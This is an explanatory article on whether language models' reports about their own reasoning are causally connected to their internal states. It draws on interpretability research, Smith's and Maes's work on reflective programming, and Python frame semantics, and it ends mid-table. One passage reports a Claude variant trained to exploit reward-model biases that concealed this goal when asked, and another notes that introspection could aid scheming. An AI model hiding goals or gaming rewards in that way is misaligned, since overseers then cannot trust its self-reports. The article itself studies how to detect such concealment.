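# Causally connected self-models and the trustworthiness of AI introspective reports

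## What is an introspective report, and how does a language model produce one?

An introspective report is a statement that someone makes about their own states, reasoning or goals, such as "I'm hungry", "I picked the cheaper one" or "I did it by long division". Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, produce such statements all the time, usually because a user asks for one. Even for humans, nobody has settled what introspection is. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) describes a debate in which some scholars tie it closely to consciousness and others regard it as an elaborate illusion. The question about language models is narrower, namely when the text of a model's report on itself (a *self-report*) is evidence about the model that wrote it.

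When a user asks Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, for 36 + 59 in one word, the model answers 95. When the user asks how it got there, it replies that it added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a trace of the computation behind the 95. Two paths ran in parallel, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other working out its last digit, and the model combined them to get the answer. The schoolbook method did not appear in the trace.

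The tracing method captures only a fraction of what the network computes, as Anthropic acknowledges, so it cannot strictly rule out a carry. But the network would probably have given the same explanation whatever method it had used, whether it had carried or looked the answer up in a memorised table, because carrying is what people describe when asked about addition. This is a more serious problem than the explanation being wrong.

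For a model's account of its own computation to be evidence about that computation, the account must at least depend on it, so that a different computation would have led to a different account. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, calls this requirement *grounding*. Programmers in the 1980s who wrote programs that inspect themselves wanted a stricter *causal connection*, in which changing either the description or the thing described also changes the other. A *confabulation* is a sincere-sounding account that the system produced without consulting the state or process it describes.

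### Why ask the model at all

Anthropic's researchers learned about the model's arithmetic by looking inside the network. This works better than asking the model, but it is slow. In March 2025, Anthropic estimated that it took a few hours of human effort for a prompt of only tens of words. Asking the model a question takes almost no effort, and anyone can do it.

The most pressing use of introspective reports is finding hidden goals. In one experiment, researchers trained a variant of Claude to exploit the known biases of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. According to Anthropic, the variant tended not to reveal this goal when asked directly, although the researchers could find signs of it in the network. An honest and well-informed self-report would have revealed the goal without that search.

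People also want to check a model's reasoning, for example to learn what a recommendation was based on. Lindsey expects that grounded answers could make models more transparent to their users, and adds, more speculatively, that the same ability might help a model deceive or scheme. Another question is whether these systems have states that matter morally. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) links the study of self-reports to frameworks for assessing AI welfare and moral status, but notes that researchers have known for some time that the reports are unreliable.

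### From tokens to activations

A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 entries. The network uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. A chatbot produces all its text this way, including what it writes about itself.

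The usual design for a language model is the *transformer*. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model that introspection researchers have used, has 64 layers. The numbers that the network computes at a given layer and token are called *activations*. Each token position has a running vector, called the *residual stream*, which is usually several thousand numbers long. Every layer reads from this vector and adds to it. *J-Space*, an online explainer, compares the residual stream to a memory or communication channel that the parts of the network share.

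Write $\mathbf{h}_i^{\ell}$ for the residual stream at token position $i$ after layer $\ell$. After the last layer, $L$, the network converts the vector into probabilities for the next token:

$$\mathbf{p}_i = \operatorname{softmax}(U\mathbf{h}_i^{L})$$

Here $U$ is a table of learned numbers used to compute a score for every vocabulary entry, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

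Each layer has one component that processes each position separately and another, *attention*, that moves information between positions. Attention computes a *query* vector at the current position and compares it with a *key* vector at that position and each earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more that position's *value* vector contributes to the current residual stream. Software caches the keys and values so that the network doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. This cache matters for introspection because it holds products of the network's own earlier processing as well as information about which words appeared.

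### What a later token can read

Which earlier states can the network get at, then, when it writes a sentence about itself? Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, set out the two channels through which information passes from one position to another:

$$\text{attention: } \mathbf{h}_i^{\ell} \to \mathbf{h}_j^{\ell+1} \quad (i \le j)$$

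$$\text{token feedback: top layer at position } i \;\to\; \text{chosen token } x_{i+1} \;\to\; \text{bottom of the stack at position } i+1$$

Attention carries information forward in the text and up through the layers. A state at layer 40 can influence layer 41 and above at later tokens, but not layer 40 or below. Layer 20 also cannot use what layer 40 computes at the same token. Information from layer 40 can reach lower layers only through the token $x_{i+1}$ that the software picks, which re-enters at the bottom as ordinary input. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most $\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 17$ bits, while the vector used to produce it has thousands of entries.

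This restriction also affects ordinary tasks. Tirosh and colleagues cite an experiment on two-step questions in which networks sometimes completed the first step in too late a layer to finish the second. Copying the late result back into an earlier layer corrected up to 66% of the failures. Engineers can avoid this limit by changing the standard design. *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* (2020) proposed a transformer whose memory sums the representations from all layers, so that every later computation can use them. Tirosh and colleagues instead feed a condensed form of the output probabilities back into the model with each token.

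In the addition case, the network computes the sum at the position just before "95" appears. When the user asks how, the cache still holds keys and values from that position, including those from the layers where the rough estimate and the last digit arose. Higher layers can read them while the model writes its explanation, so the architecture would have allowed the network to consult traces of its own arithmetic. Anything that appeared only at the very top of the stack is lost, apart from the "95" itself. The network can also use a cached trace only if it has learned to retrieve it for this kind of question and put it into words.

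Some tests in *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) included a document in the prompt that told the model it could introspect. The document gives the number of routes by which information can travel $m$ tokens forward and $n$ layers up, one step at a time, as $\binom{m+n}{n}$, which is 184,756 for ten tokens and ten layers. The existence of these routes refutes the claim that a transformer cannot, even in principle, reach its own earlier states, but their number is not evidence that a network uses any of them to describe itself. The explanation of 36 + 59 seems to be a case where the network did not.

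### Where the model's manner of speaking comes from

Training sets the network's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it turns input into activations. The weights normally stay fixed during a conversation, while the network computes new activations for every token. A model could describe how it generally behaves using information stored in its weights, but it needs some access to its activations to describe what it is computing now.

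Training has two main phases. In *pretraining*, developers run the network over an enormous amount of text and adjust its weights so that it gives higher probability to the token that comes next in the text. The network can then continue almost any document, whether a chemistry paper or a diary. *Post-training* turns the network into an assistant with a set manner and character, typically by training it on example conversations and rewarding preferred answers.

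Post-training can shape much of what a model writes about itself. *Is Claude's genuine uncertainty performative?* quotes Anthropic's system card (a developer's report on a model's testing and safety) for Claude Mythos. When people asked the model about its own experiences, it often replied with phrases like "I genuinely don't know what I am". Anthropic's researchers used influence functions, which estimate which training examples contributed most to an output, and often traced these replies to character-training data about uncertainty over model consciousness. Anthropic found this relatively unsurprising, since the document it uses to shape Claude's character raises the same uncertainties. The uncertainty may be reasonable, but a reader who takes such a reply as the result of introspection should know that much of its content came from training.

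A model's *self-model*, meaning whatever inside it represents the system itself, may be based more on descriptions of older AI systems in its pretraining text than on its own behaviour. In *LLMs don't know who they are*, Variengien (2026) asked the latest Claude and OpenAI models which model they were, without the operator's standing instructions, which normally supply the answer. The models identified with their family but did not know their tier or version. Claude Fable 5.2 and the lower-tier Haiku 5.5 estimated that they would get similar scores on an index of AI capabilities. Their estimates barely changed when they had free access to the web and to coding tools, which they could have used to test themselves. These are quick experiments, and Variengien is tentative about the cause.

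### Concepts as directions

To compare a self-report with the state it describes, someone has to know the state. A list of several thousand numbers means nothing on its face, but researchers have had a good deal of success in treating concepts as directions in the space of possible activations. Lindsey obtained such directions by subtraction. The recipe is to give the model the prompt "Tell me about bread", record the residual stream at a chosen layer just before the reply begins, do the same for many other words, and subtract the average of the others:

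$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{bread}} = \mathbf{h}_{\text{bread}} - \operatorname{mean}(\mathbf{h}_{\text{other words}})$$

Features the prompts share (an English request, a reply about to start) mostly cancel, and what remains is largely specific to bread. In a variant of this method, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues paired prompts that asked the model to talk about a concept with prompts that asked it to talk about anything, and extracted the main direction along which the activations differed.

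A researcher can then add the vector to the residual stream while the network runs, replacing $\mathbf{h}$ with $\mathbf{h} + \alpha\mathbf{v}$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. A vector used this way is called a *steering vector*. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues added the "cat" vector while their model was writing, it started to talk about cats unprompted. To remove a concept, the researcher subtracts the part of the activation that lies along its direction, which leaves $\mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{h}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{v}})\hat{\mathbf{v}}$, where $\hat{\mathbf{v}}$ is $\mathbf{v}$ scaled to length one.

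Anthropic gives an example of both kinds of edit, made with a different technique for locating concepts. Claude was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and a representation of "rabbit" was already active before the second line began. When the researchers subtracted the "rabbit" representation, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. These changes show that the representation helped cause the model's output and was not merely correlated with it.

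It is hard to establish exactly what a steering vector stands for inside a network, and Lindsey warns that these vectors may carry meanings besides the intended one. Even so, a researcher who steers a model knows something about its internal state because they put it there, and a psychologist rarely has such knowledge of a human subject. *Concept injection*, in which a researcher adds a known concept to the activations and then asks the model about its state, depends on this knowledge.

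### Why conversation alone cannot settle it

Talking to a model at length and judging whether its answers ring true is not enough to tell whether it is introspecting, because its training text is full of people introspecting in diaries, first-person novels, interviews, and students' explanations of how they solved a problem. Lindsey describes these demonstrations as a "playbook" for acting like an introspective agent, which a model can follow whether or not it is one. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the character Anthropic wants for its model, the company expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default because human text played such a large part in its training.

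*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) considers two ways a model might come to write "I am uncertain about this answer". The network might have monitored its own processing and found the answer shaky, or it might be reproducing what people tend to write at such a point in a text. Either process would produce the same words, and the words could often be right even in the second case, because the questions that make people hedge are often hard for models too. Follow-up questions don't settle which process was at work, because the same network answers them in the same way.

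A model's denial that it has an inner state is no more reliable than a claim that it has one. Post-training may teach a model that an AI should deny having inner states, and Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, counts denials that stem from a model's identity as an AI among the complications in this research. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues planted a concept in a model's earlier activations and asked whether it detected one. By default, the model's most likely answer was still "no", although its intermediate layers carried a clear signal that something had been planted.

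Anyone who knows independently which version of a model they are talking to, or how the network added two numbers, can recognise a false report in conversation. A correct report is harder to interpret, because a good imitation of introspection may also be correct. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) therefore reserves the word "introspection" for self-reports that match the model's actual behaviour and also have the right cause. Transcripts can show the match, but establishing the cause requires changing the state being reported, keeping the conversation the same, and seeing whether the report changes too.

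## What does "causally connected" mean in reflective programming?

In June 1976 Brian Cantwell Smith, a graduate student spending the summer at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, tried to describe the programming language KRL in KRL itself. Danny Bobrow and Terry Winograd were developing KRL for representing knowledge, and Smith took up the exercise mainly to learn the language. He never finished, but he came away with the idea of a system whose description of itself would take part in running it. His MIT doctoral thesis, *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages* (Smith, 1982), showed how to build one.

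Deleting the KRL description would not have changed how KRL ran, even if the description had been correct in every detail. Henry Thompson, who belonged to the same research group, writes in the foreword to Smith's *Computational Reflections* that in KRL's planned successor, data about other parts of the system would be "more than just commentary".

### More than a true description

A *reflective* system, in Smith's sense, can reason about its own operations and act on its conclusions. In *Reflection and Semantics in Lisp* (1984), Smith gave three requirements for such a system. First, its data must include an account of itself, because self-reference alone gives it nothing to reason with. Second, that account must be systematically linked to the system. Third, the system needs a vantage point far enough from its own workings to bring them into focus, but close enough to see the important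 details.

Smith illustrates a missing causal connection with a drunk who lectures on the evils of drink without realising that the lecture applies to them. Everything in the lecture may be right, but the drunk would give the same lecture when sober, and giving it doesn't make them stop drinking.

Smith requires the account to be *causally connected* to the system as well as "descriptive and true". The connection must run both ways, from events to the description and from the description back to events. He compares this to a magic kingdom where you could automatically get a recipe from a cake and a cake from a recipe. Mathematics has much self-reference, such as statements about their own provability, but no causal connection of this kind, because mathematical systems don't run.

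His fuller example is a canoeist who capsizes in difficult rapids and swims ashore to work out what went wrong. The canoeist needs a description of what they were doing at the moment of the accident. Even an accurate general description of themselves would be useless, because it would have been the same whatever they had done with the paddle. This is the direction from state to description. The canoeist's thinking also has to change what they do, since merely contemplating "a wonderful theory of an improved you" does no good. They have to get back in the water and paddle as the new theory prescribes, which is the direction from description to state.

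Debuggers already worked in both directions. A debugger pauses a running program so that a programmer can see what it is doing. It reads the program's *stack frames*, which record the procedures under way and the values of their variables. Smith points out that these records are descriptions of the program's state, in a rather inelegant language, and that they are always available and always true. They have to be, because the program uses them to run. A programmer can also type in a new value, and the debugger alters the program's state to match. Finding a vantage point was harder, and programmers typically made a debugger work around its own stack frames so that it didn't interfere with itself.

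The thesis chapter *Computational Reflection and Open Systems* reserves the word "reflection" for systems that reason about themselves. A debugger usually examines some other program, so causal connection can exist without self-reference. The same distinction applies to experiments in which a researcher reads and edits a language model's activations. The researcher has the kind of access to the network that a debugger's user has to a program, but whether the network has any such access to itself is a separate question.

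### One delay, described four ways

Suppose a program downloads pages from a website and waits 5 seconds between requests to avoid overloading the site. If the site responds slowly, the program lengthens the delay to 10 seconds. The delay could be described in several places.

The programmer may have written a comment in the code, "waits 5 seconds between requests". Computers ignore comments, so changing either the comment or the delay leaves the other unchanged. The program may also keep a log, adding a line with the current delay whenever the delay changes, but editing the log doesn't affect the program. It may read a settings file once, when it starts. Editing that file changes the delay at the next start, but the file stays the same when the program slows itself down. Finally, the program reads the delay from a variable before every wait. Someone with a debugger can watch this variable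 change and can also edit it to change the delay.

| Description | After the program raises the delay to 10 | If someone changes the description to 20 | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment | Still gives 5 | No effect on the delay | None |
| Log | New line gives 10 | No effect on the delay | State to description |
| Settings file | Still gives 5 | Delay is 20 after a restart | Description to state |
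| Live variable | Gives 10 | Delay is 20 from the next wait | Both |

When the program has just started and logged its first delay, all four descriptions correctly give it as 5 seconds. Someone who wants to know how each description is connected to the delay can't tell by reading them, and has to change the delay and see whether the descriptions change, then change each description and see whether the delay changes.

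A link does not make a description true, either. If the programmer recorded the delay in milliseconds but labelled it as seconds, every line of the log would depend on the delay and still be wrong. The live variable has an effect only because the program keeps reading it. If the programmer rewrote the program to copy the variable's value once at the start and use the copy from then on, changing the variable would no longer do anything, even though its name and contents were the same as before.

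Lindsey's grounding criterion for language models requires the same kind of link that the log has. A model could meet it perfectly and still be unable to change its state by changing its description of that state.

### Maes's definition

The standard definition comes from Pattie Maes's 1987 paper *Concepts and Experiments in Computational Reflection*. She calls a system causally connected to its domain if its internal structures and the domain they represent are linked so that a change in either "leads to a corresponding effect upon the other". The word "corresponding" excludes the mislabelled log, whose entries change with the delay but don't match it.

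The domain can be anything. Maes's example is a program that steers a robot arm and holds data representing the arm's position. If someone pushes the arm, the data change to match, and if the program changes the data, the arm moves to the new position. A reflective system is one whose domain includes itself. Maes concludes that such a system always has an accurate representation of itself and always behaves in accordance with that representation.

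In *Computational reflection* (1988), a longer and more careful version of the paper, Maes promises an accurate representation only of *aspects* of the system. Representations always leave something out, and every system has a kernel that it could not expose to modification and still keep running. Maes also notes that Smith was by then using "introspection" for what they had both called "reflection". He kept "reflection" for a kind of system nobody had yet built, one that can also represent itself in relation to the world around it, for example by judging whether its data describe that world accurately.

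### How 3-Lisp works

Smith demonstrated the idea with 3-Lisp, a variant of Lisp. Lisp suits the purpose because Lisp programs have the same form as Lisp data, so one program can easily take another apart.

An *interpreter* is a program that carries out another program step by step. Besides the expression it is working on, a Lisp interpreter has to keep track of two things that an ordinary program cannot access. The *environment* is the list of variables and their current values. The *continuation* is whatever remains to be done with the result of the present step. While the interpreter is working out the multiplication in 2 + (3 × 4), the continuation is to add 2 to the result and then carry on with the rest of the program.

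Lisp programmers had long been writing Lisp interpreters in Lisp itself, known as *metacircular* interpreters. Each is a detailed account of how Lisp works, and is correct in the sense that an entire program run through it gives the usual results, only more slowly. Smith nevertheless says that such interpreters are not causally connected with the systems they model. Code running inside a metacircular interpreter can't look up the value that the real interpreter has given a variable. If the metacircular interpreter reaches an exit instruction, it processes the instruction but does not itself exit. It is a working model of a Lisp system, but the Lisp system running underneath it is unaffected.

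3-Lisp is based on an imagined infinite stack of copies of a metacircular interpreter, which Smith calls a tower. The first copy runs the user's program, and each of the others runs the copy below it. Each level has its own environment and continuation. The tower alone is only a stack of models, which Smith connected by adding *reflective procedures*. When a program calls an ordinary procedure, the interpreter one level up interprets it as usual. When the program calls a reflective procedure, that interpreter executes it directly, as if it were one of the interpreter's own subroutines, and passes it the program's current environment and continuation. One line of the interpreter's code does this, and Smith describes it as the essence of 3-Lisp.

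Maes gives a small example that works in languages of this type. A program sets $x$ to 36 and then divides $x$ by the result of calling a reflective function on $y$, a variable with no value. The function returns the variable's value if it has one and otherwise sets the variable to 1. The computation runs as follows.

1. The interpreter looks up $x$ and reaches the call. Since the function is reflective, the interpreter doesn't try to look up $y$, which would cause an error. It passes the bare name "y" to the function, along with the environment ($x$ is 36) and the continuation (divide 36 by whatever comes back).
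2. The function runs at the interpreter's level. It searches the environment for $y$, finds nothing, adds an entry giving $y$ the value 1, and hands 1 to the continuation.
3. The interpreter puts the altered environment into effect and resumes the program, which divides 36 by 1 and returns 36.

If the program had set $y$ to 12 beforehand, the function would have found that value and the answer would have been 3.

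In step 1 the program's state becomes data that the program can examine, and in step 3 that data becomes the program's state. *The Mystery of the Tower Revealed* (Wand and Friedman, 1988) calls the first operation *reification* and the second *reflection*. Together they provide the two directions of causal connection in a programming language. A reflective procedure can also use them in more drastic ways. One of Smith's examples ignores the continuation it receives, which is the rest of the program, and returns "QUIT!", so the rest of the program never runs.

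Wand and Friedman had shown earlier that a useful kind of reflection is possible without a tower, so the causal link can't depend on one. The tower seems mainly to give reflective code a separate level to run on. There the code has its own environment and continuation, so it can rearrange the program below without disrupting its own execution. Code at the next level up can reflect on it in turn, and Smith's thesis had required this to be possible to arbitrary depth.

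An infinite tower can be built because all but a finite number of its levels only ever run the standard interpreter. That interpreter is written to accumulate no information of its own as it runs, so a single finite program can do the work of all those levels. Smith's version was about 50 lines of code.

### Why the description stays accurate

According to Maes, a 3-Lisp program's description of itself can't go out of date because the interpreter code that the program can inspect is the same code that runs it. She calls this *procedural reflection* and writes that "there is not really a causal connection problem". Nobody has to check the description against the system to keep it accurate, just as nobody has to check that the live variable in the download program is up to date.

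In this arrangement, the same code must be clear enough to reason about and fast enough to run everything. These aims often conflict, so some researchers tried to separate the two roles. In *declarative reflection*, the self-representation is a set of statements about the system, for example that a computation must stay within a time or memory limit. Such statements are closer to what people usually mean by a self-description, and they can express things that no single piece of the interpreter's code does.

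But a statement that a computation will finish in two seconds doesn't make it finish in two seconds. The interpreter has to find a way to run the program that complies with the statement, and Maes thinks it would need to be more intelligent to do this. She considers it an open question how far anyone could build such systems, and names only two attempts worth mentioning. She also treats the distinction as a matter of degree. FOL, a system for formal reasoning, used one technique to keep its self-representation accurate and another to make the representation affect what the system did. She says it was much harder than in the procedural case to prove that the two techniques together kept the system and its representation consistent.

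Even procedural reflection guarantees accuracy only in the terms that the self-representation uses. Maes compares three correct descriptions of a Lisp interpreter. The first, a very short one, mentions the environment and the continuation but treats the interpreter as a single opaque step. The second is longer and spells out how the interpreter handles each type of expression, so a program could change, say, the rule for finding a variable's value. But it never mentions the continuation, so a program relying on it could not examine or alter what happens next. The third describes everything in terms of machine registers, which helps in studying time and memory use but hides the interpreter's recursive structure. A causally connected self-model can therefore be accurate about everything it covers and still omit what somebody wants to know.

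Letting a description change the system it describes also makes the system's behaviour harder for outsiders to predict. Maes warns that once a program can modify its own interpretation, its source code is no longer a reliable guide to its behaviour, because the program or its interpreter may have changed by the time it runs.

### A current example in Python

Python, one of the most widely used programming languages, has both a connected and an unconnected description of the same state. While a Python function is running, its local variables belong to a record called a *frame*. A programmer can get at them through the built-in function `locals()` or through an attribute of the frame called `f_locals`. Since version 3.13, `locals()` called inside a function returns an independent snapshot, while Python's release notes describe `f_locals` as a "write-through proxy", meaning that anything written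 to it goes straight to the variables. A few lines of code bring out the difference:

```python
import sys

def f():
    x = 1
    snapshot = locals()
    view = sys._getframe().f_locals
    x = 2
    print(snapshot["x"], view["x"])   # prints 1 2
    snapshot["x"] = 3
    print(x)                          # prints 2
    view["x"] = 4
    print(x)                          # prints 4

f()
```

The first `print` tests whether a change to the state reaches the description. After `x` changes to 2, the view gives the new value and the snapshot still gives the old one. The other two test whether a change to the description reaches the state, and only the change made through the view does. Like a line in a log, the snapshot was accurate when Python made it from the real variable, but later changes to either one don't affect the other.

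Through Python 3.12, `f_locals` was also a copy. *PEP 667* (Shannon and Gao, 2021), the proposal that led to the change, describes the problems this caused. A debugger that altered the copy had to call a separate routine to write the changes back to the variables, and without that call the changes might never reach them. Writing back could also overwrite newer values with old ones if the program had changed the variables in the meantime. In one of the proposal's examples, a function sets `x` to 1, tries to change it to 2 through `f_locals`, and prints it. Python 3.12 printed 1. The remedy was the same as in procedural reflection, to stop keeping two versions. The new `f_locals` is always in sync with the variables "because it is a view of it, not a copy of it".

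The link is still limited, because a programmer can't create or delete a local variable through the view. If a programmer adds an entry under a name that the function doesn't use as a local variable, the entry stays visible in the view, but code that tries to use it as a local variable fails with an error. Shannon and Gao specify both limits in advance, so users of `f_locals` know which changes they can't make through the view.

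### What the guarantee rests on

Designers built the causal connection into each of these systems, and a mechanism enforces it. Maes's definition of a reflective language requires the interpreter to give a running program access to data representing the program and to guarantee that the data and the program stay causally connected.

An older medical example shows what can happen if the second duty is neglected. EMYCIN was a toolkit for building expert systems, programs that reach conclusions by applying rules. Maes quotes a rule for concluding that no factors interfere with a patient's bleeding if it is not known whether any do. The condition concerns the system's own knowledge, so it is trivially true before the system has investigated. Because EMYCIN could in principle apply its rules in any order, its interpreter contained special code, which Maes calls obscure, to hold such rules back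 until the system had tried every ordinary rule that might settle the question. Without that code, the program could have concluded that there were no such factors before checking for them.

Language models have no component that does this. The 1980s work was about programming languages, so applying it to neural networks extends it, but the comparison is fairly direct. When a model writes that it carried the 1, the software running it doesn't compare that sentence with the activations that led to the sum, or adjust the activations to fit the sentence. The sentence does go back into the network as input and may well affect what the network computes next, but no mechanism makes that effect correspond to what the sentence means.

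Training could still have produced some connections between a network's states and its descriptions of them without anyone designing them. No interpreter would guarantee these connections, so they might hold for one kind of state and fail for another, or disappear when the wording of the question changes. The only way to know is to test each case.

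## How can a self-report be true and still be disconnected?

A chatbot that describes itself as a transformer-based language model is usually right. Lindsey gives this as an example of an accurate self-report that isn't grounded, since the model learned the description in training and doesn't inspect its architecture to produce it. If the developers had trained a different architecture on the same text, the model would probably describe itself in the same words and be wrong. Even when the description is true, it has no causal connection, in Smith's sense, to the system it is about.

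### Five routes to a true sentence

Suppose a model is advising someone on their savings, and the activations that will determine its recommendation lean towards the cautious option. The model writes "I'm leaning towards the cautious option", which is true. It could have come to write that in at least five ways.

The model could be recalling text that portrays AI assistants as cautious. It could be inferring its leaning from its own earlier output, such as two paragraphs it has just written warning about shares. It could be working through the choice again and reporting the option it reaches. The sentence and the leaning could share a cause, because training on thousands of cautious answers might separately teach a model to give cautious advice and to call itself cautious. Or the network could be reading its own state, in which case the activations that make it lean towards caution also cause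 it to write "cautious".

To tell these apart, imagine that a researcher changes the network's internal state so that it leans towards shares, but leaves the conversation unchanged. A report based on recalled text, on inference from the two paragraphs of warnings, or on past training would stay the same. A network that works out its choice again may well pick the cautious option, because the researcher changed the earlier leaning and not the dispositions that produced it. Only a network that reads the state will now report that it leans towards shares, so only reading connects the state to the description.

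Inference from earlier output is the least clear-cut of the other four, because the state did help produce the text. But that influence passes through words that anyone can see or alter, so if somebody edits the two paragraphs, the self-report will change to match.

*Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs*, an online essay, gives reasons to expect that models would take the other routes first. In pretraining, a network predicts text that other people wrote, and modeling those people helps far more than reading its own activations would. Later training rewards helpful answers, or code and proofs that pass a check, and the essay's author sees no straightforward account of how introspection would help there either. Even if training produced a mechanism for reading one kind of state, it might not work for any other kind. These doubts apply to models that nobody trained to introspect. The author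 thinks introspection is a feasible goal for deliberate training.

### Why accuracy in ordinary use proves little

An example with invented numbers shows how far accuracy and connection can come apart. A model marks student essays. Each essay comes with a note saying whether the writer is a beginner or an advanced student, and the note tips an internal state of the network towards lenient or strict marking. The state comes out as the note calls for 95% of the time. When someone asks the model how strictly it is marking, its answer also fits the note 95% of the time, because it is common knowledge that teachers go easier on beginners. The answer does not depend on the state at all, and slips in one are independent of slips in the other. Answer and state agree when both follow the note or both depart from it:

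$$0.95 \times 0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.905$$

About 90.5% of these self-reports are correct when checked against the network, so someone who saw this might reasonably conclude that the model can tell how it is marking.

Now a researcher overrides the note's effect on the state and sets the state by flipping a coin. The model's answers still follow the note, which has nothing to do with the coin, so they agree with the state only half the time:

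$$0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.05 = 0.5$$

By contrast, a second model's answer comes from the state itself, through a noisy mechanism that gets it wrong 15% of the time. Its self-reports are 85% accurate whether the note or the coin sets the state.

| Source of the answer | Accuracy in ordinary use | Accuracy when the state departs from the note | Accuracy when a coin sets the state |
|---|---|---|---|
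| The note | 90.5% | 5% | 50% |
| The state | 85% | 85% | 85% |

Anyone choosing between these models by their accuracy in ordinary use would choose the disconnected one. The middle column covers the one essay in twenty where the state departs from the note, for example when the model is marking a beginner harshly. Self-reports would be most useful in these cases, but the disconnected model gets 95% of them wrong, and they are too rare to affect its average much. A hidden goal is the same kind of case, because everything in the context suggests that the model has the ordinary goal.

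Real self-reports could draw on both the state and the note. If a fraction $\lambda$ of the answers come from the state and the rest from the note, accuracy under the coin flip is $0.5 + 0.35\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.5$ this is 67.5%. Accuracy in ordinary use is 87.75%, which is close to the accuracy in either pure case. The experiment can therefore measure how strong a connection is as well as whether there is one.

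But it only works if the researcher changes the state and nothing else. If the researcher instead shuffled the notes among the essays, agreement would again be 90.5%, because each new note would change both the state and the answer.

### What researchers require of introspection

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) call a self-report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism of the model and is causally linked to that state or mechanism. They deliberately don't require direct or privileged access, partly because philosophers dispute whether humans have it. On some accounts, people work out their own states much as they work out other people's.

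Even this definition excludes many self-reports. When Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process, it listed six steps. The last included reading the poem aloud several times, which the model had no way of doing. They think by far the most plausible explanation is that the model was imitating how people describe their own writing, so they don't count its account as introspection.

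Their positive example concerns *sampling temperature*, a setting that controls how adventurous the software is when it picks the next token. The software divides the network's scores by the temperature $T$ before turning them into probabilities:

$$\mathbf{p}_i = \operatorname{softmax}\left(\frac{U\mathbf{h}_i^{L}}{T}\right)$$

If the best token scores 2 points above another, it is $e^{2/T}$ times as likely to be picked at temperature $T$. That is about 55 times at $T = 0.5$ and about 4 times at $T = 1.5$, so unusual words turn up much more often at the higher temperature. The software applies the temperature after the network's last layer, so the network has no direct access to it. When the network processes later tokens, the only evidence of the temperature is which words the software has already picked.

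When Gemini Pro 1.0 was asked directly to estimate its sampling temperature, it usually replied that it didn't have one, and some replies confused the setting with body temperature. Comșa and Shanahan then asked it to write a sentence about elephants and estimate the temperature from that sentence. At 0.5 it wrote "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth" and answered LOW. At 1.5 it wrote about relentless hordes stampeding across flood plains and answered HIGH. They count this as a minimal case of introspection because the temperature affected the style of the sentence, and the model reasoned from the style to its answer. They were clarifying a concept and did not measure how often the model's answers were right.

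Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, reply with an example. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature, wakes them, shows them the thermometer and asks if they have a fever. The person's answer is accurate and causally linked to the state of their body, but nobody would call it introspection. The essay on scepticism makes a related objection, that it is easy to invent "deviant" causal processes that satisfy Comșa and Shanahan's definition. For example, a high sampling temperature might garble a model's text, the user might remark that the temperature must be high, and the model might agree.

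Song and colleagues propose that a process counts as introspection only if it gives information about the system's internal states more reliably than any process an outsider with no special knowledge of the situation could use with the same amount of computation or less. This is a form of *privileged access*. The process can make mistakes, as long as the outsider would make more. A model that judges its temperature from a sentence fails this test because an outsider can read the same sentence. A model would pass if it could report something about its activations that an outsider could learn only with a probe that takes more computation. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) builds a strict version of privileged access on this proposal and compares it to hunger, which you can feel without watching your own behaviour.

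Song and colleagues also tested the temperature example. They had two GPT-4 models and two Gemini models write factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from *World of Warcraft*) at 21 temperatures from 0 to 2. Each model then judged whether its temperature was high or low. Every model nearly always answered HIGH after a crazy sentence and LOW after a factual one, whatever the actual temperature. Temperature can influence the answer, but the instruction to be crazy influences it far more.

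In a second study, they gave all four models the sentences written at temperatures of 0.5 and below or 1.5 and above, along with a description of the original prompt. The models judged their own temperatures no more accurately than they judged one another's, but accuracy was no better than chance in any condition. This is good evidence that these models had no privileged access to their temperature in this task, but the task may have been too hard to reveal an advantage. One short sentence may contain too little evidence of the temperature for any model to judge it. A model might do better with a long text, because its cached activations carry information about which tokens it had expected, which an outsider would have to estimate.

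Lindsey has the most demanding definition of the three. A model's description of its internal state has to meet four criteria:

1. *Accuracy.* The description is true. Models fail this when they claim knowledge they don't have.
2. *Grounding.* The description causally depends on the state.
3. *Internality.* The influence does not pass through the model's own output. Suppose a researcher steers a model to obsess over some concept, and after a few sentences the model remarks on its obsession. It may have learned of it by reading those sentences.
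4. *Metacognitive representation.* The network represents the state as a state of its own before or while describing it, and does not just turn the state into words.

The fourth criterion, metacognitive representation, excludes a case that meets the other three. Suppose someone asks a model what it is thinking about while a researcher stimulates neurons that push it to write "love". The model begins its reply with "I am thinking about", as the question invites, and the stimulation supplies the last word. The sentence is accurate, grounded and internal, but the network need not have registered a thought about love before the word appeared. Lindsey says his own experiments give only indirect evidence for metacognitive representation.

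The three definitions classify some cases differently:

| Self-report | Comșa and Shanahan | Song and colleagues | Lindsey |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm a transformer", recalled from training | No | No | No, not grounded |
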